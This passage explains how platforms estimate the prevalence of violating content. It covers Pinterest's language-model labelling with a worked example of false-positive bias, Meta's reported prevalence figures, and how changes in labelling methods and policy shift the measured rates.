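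Pinterest labels the sample with language models, which is about 15 times faster and more than 10 times cheaper than human review alone. Before using a model, the company checks the model's labels against majority votes of three human labels. Dobi and colleagues pay most attention to false positives when they write the prompts. At a prevalence of 0.1%, a labeller that wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless content and catches 90% of violations would give an estimate of 0.19%, almost twice the true figure. As a rule of thumb, they apply the adjusted count once the false positive rate exceeds about a tenth of the measured prevalence.

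Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) has the latest published figures from Facebook and Instagram.

| Type of content | Platform | Last quarter of 2025 | Second quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nudity and sexual activity | Facebook | 0.10–0.11% | 0.07–0.08% |
| Violent and graphic content | Facebook | 0.15–0.16% | 0.20–0.21% |
| Violent and graphic content | Instagram | 0.09–0.10% | 0.14–0.15% |

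Meta attributes the fall in nudity to language models that closed gaps in enforcement, and the rise in violent content to real-world events. Engadget's *Facebook sees rise in violent content and harassment after policy changes* gives a prevalence of 0.07% to 0.08% for bullying and harassment on Facebook in early 2025. But according to the bullying section of its *Community Standards Enforcement Report*, Meta counts only cases that reviewers can recognise without a deeper understanding of the context, so the true figure is higher by an unknown amount.

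Changes in labelling can look like changes in abuse. In Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026), the measured prevalence of nudity on Instagram rises from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11% in one quarter. Meta attributes the rise to better training and procedures for the reviewers who label the samples. It also said it would use AI to measure prevalence starting with its next reports, so small changes between late 2025 and 2026 may partly reflect the new method.

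A change in the rules has a similar effect. *Is Meta underreporting hate speech?*, an analysis by Australia's Online Hate Prevention Institute (OHPI), points out that Facebook cut its hate speech removals by 79% after January 2025 while the reported prevalence hardly moved. OHPI argues that this should be impossible if the measure works. However, Meta rewrote its hate speech policy to permit some posts about immigrants and LGBTQ people. Those posts no longer count as violations, so users could see more of them without a rise in the official figure. A fair comparison of the two periods would require labelling samples from both under the same policy.
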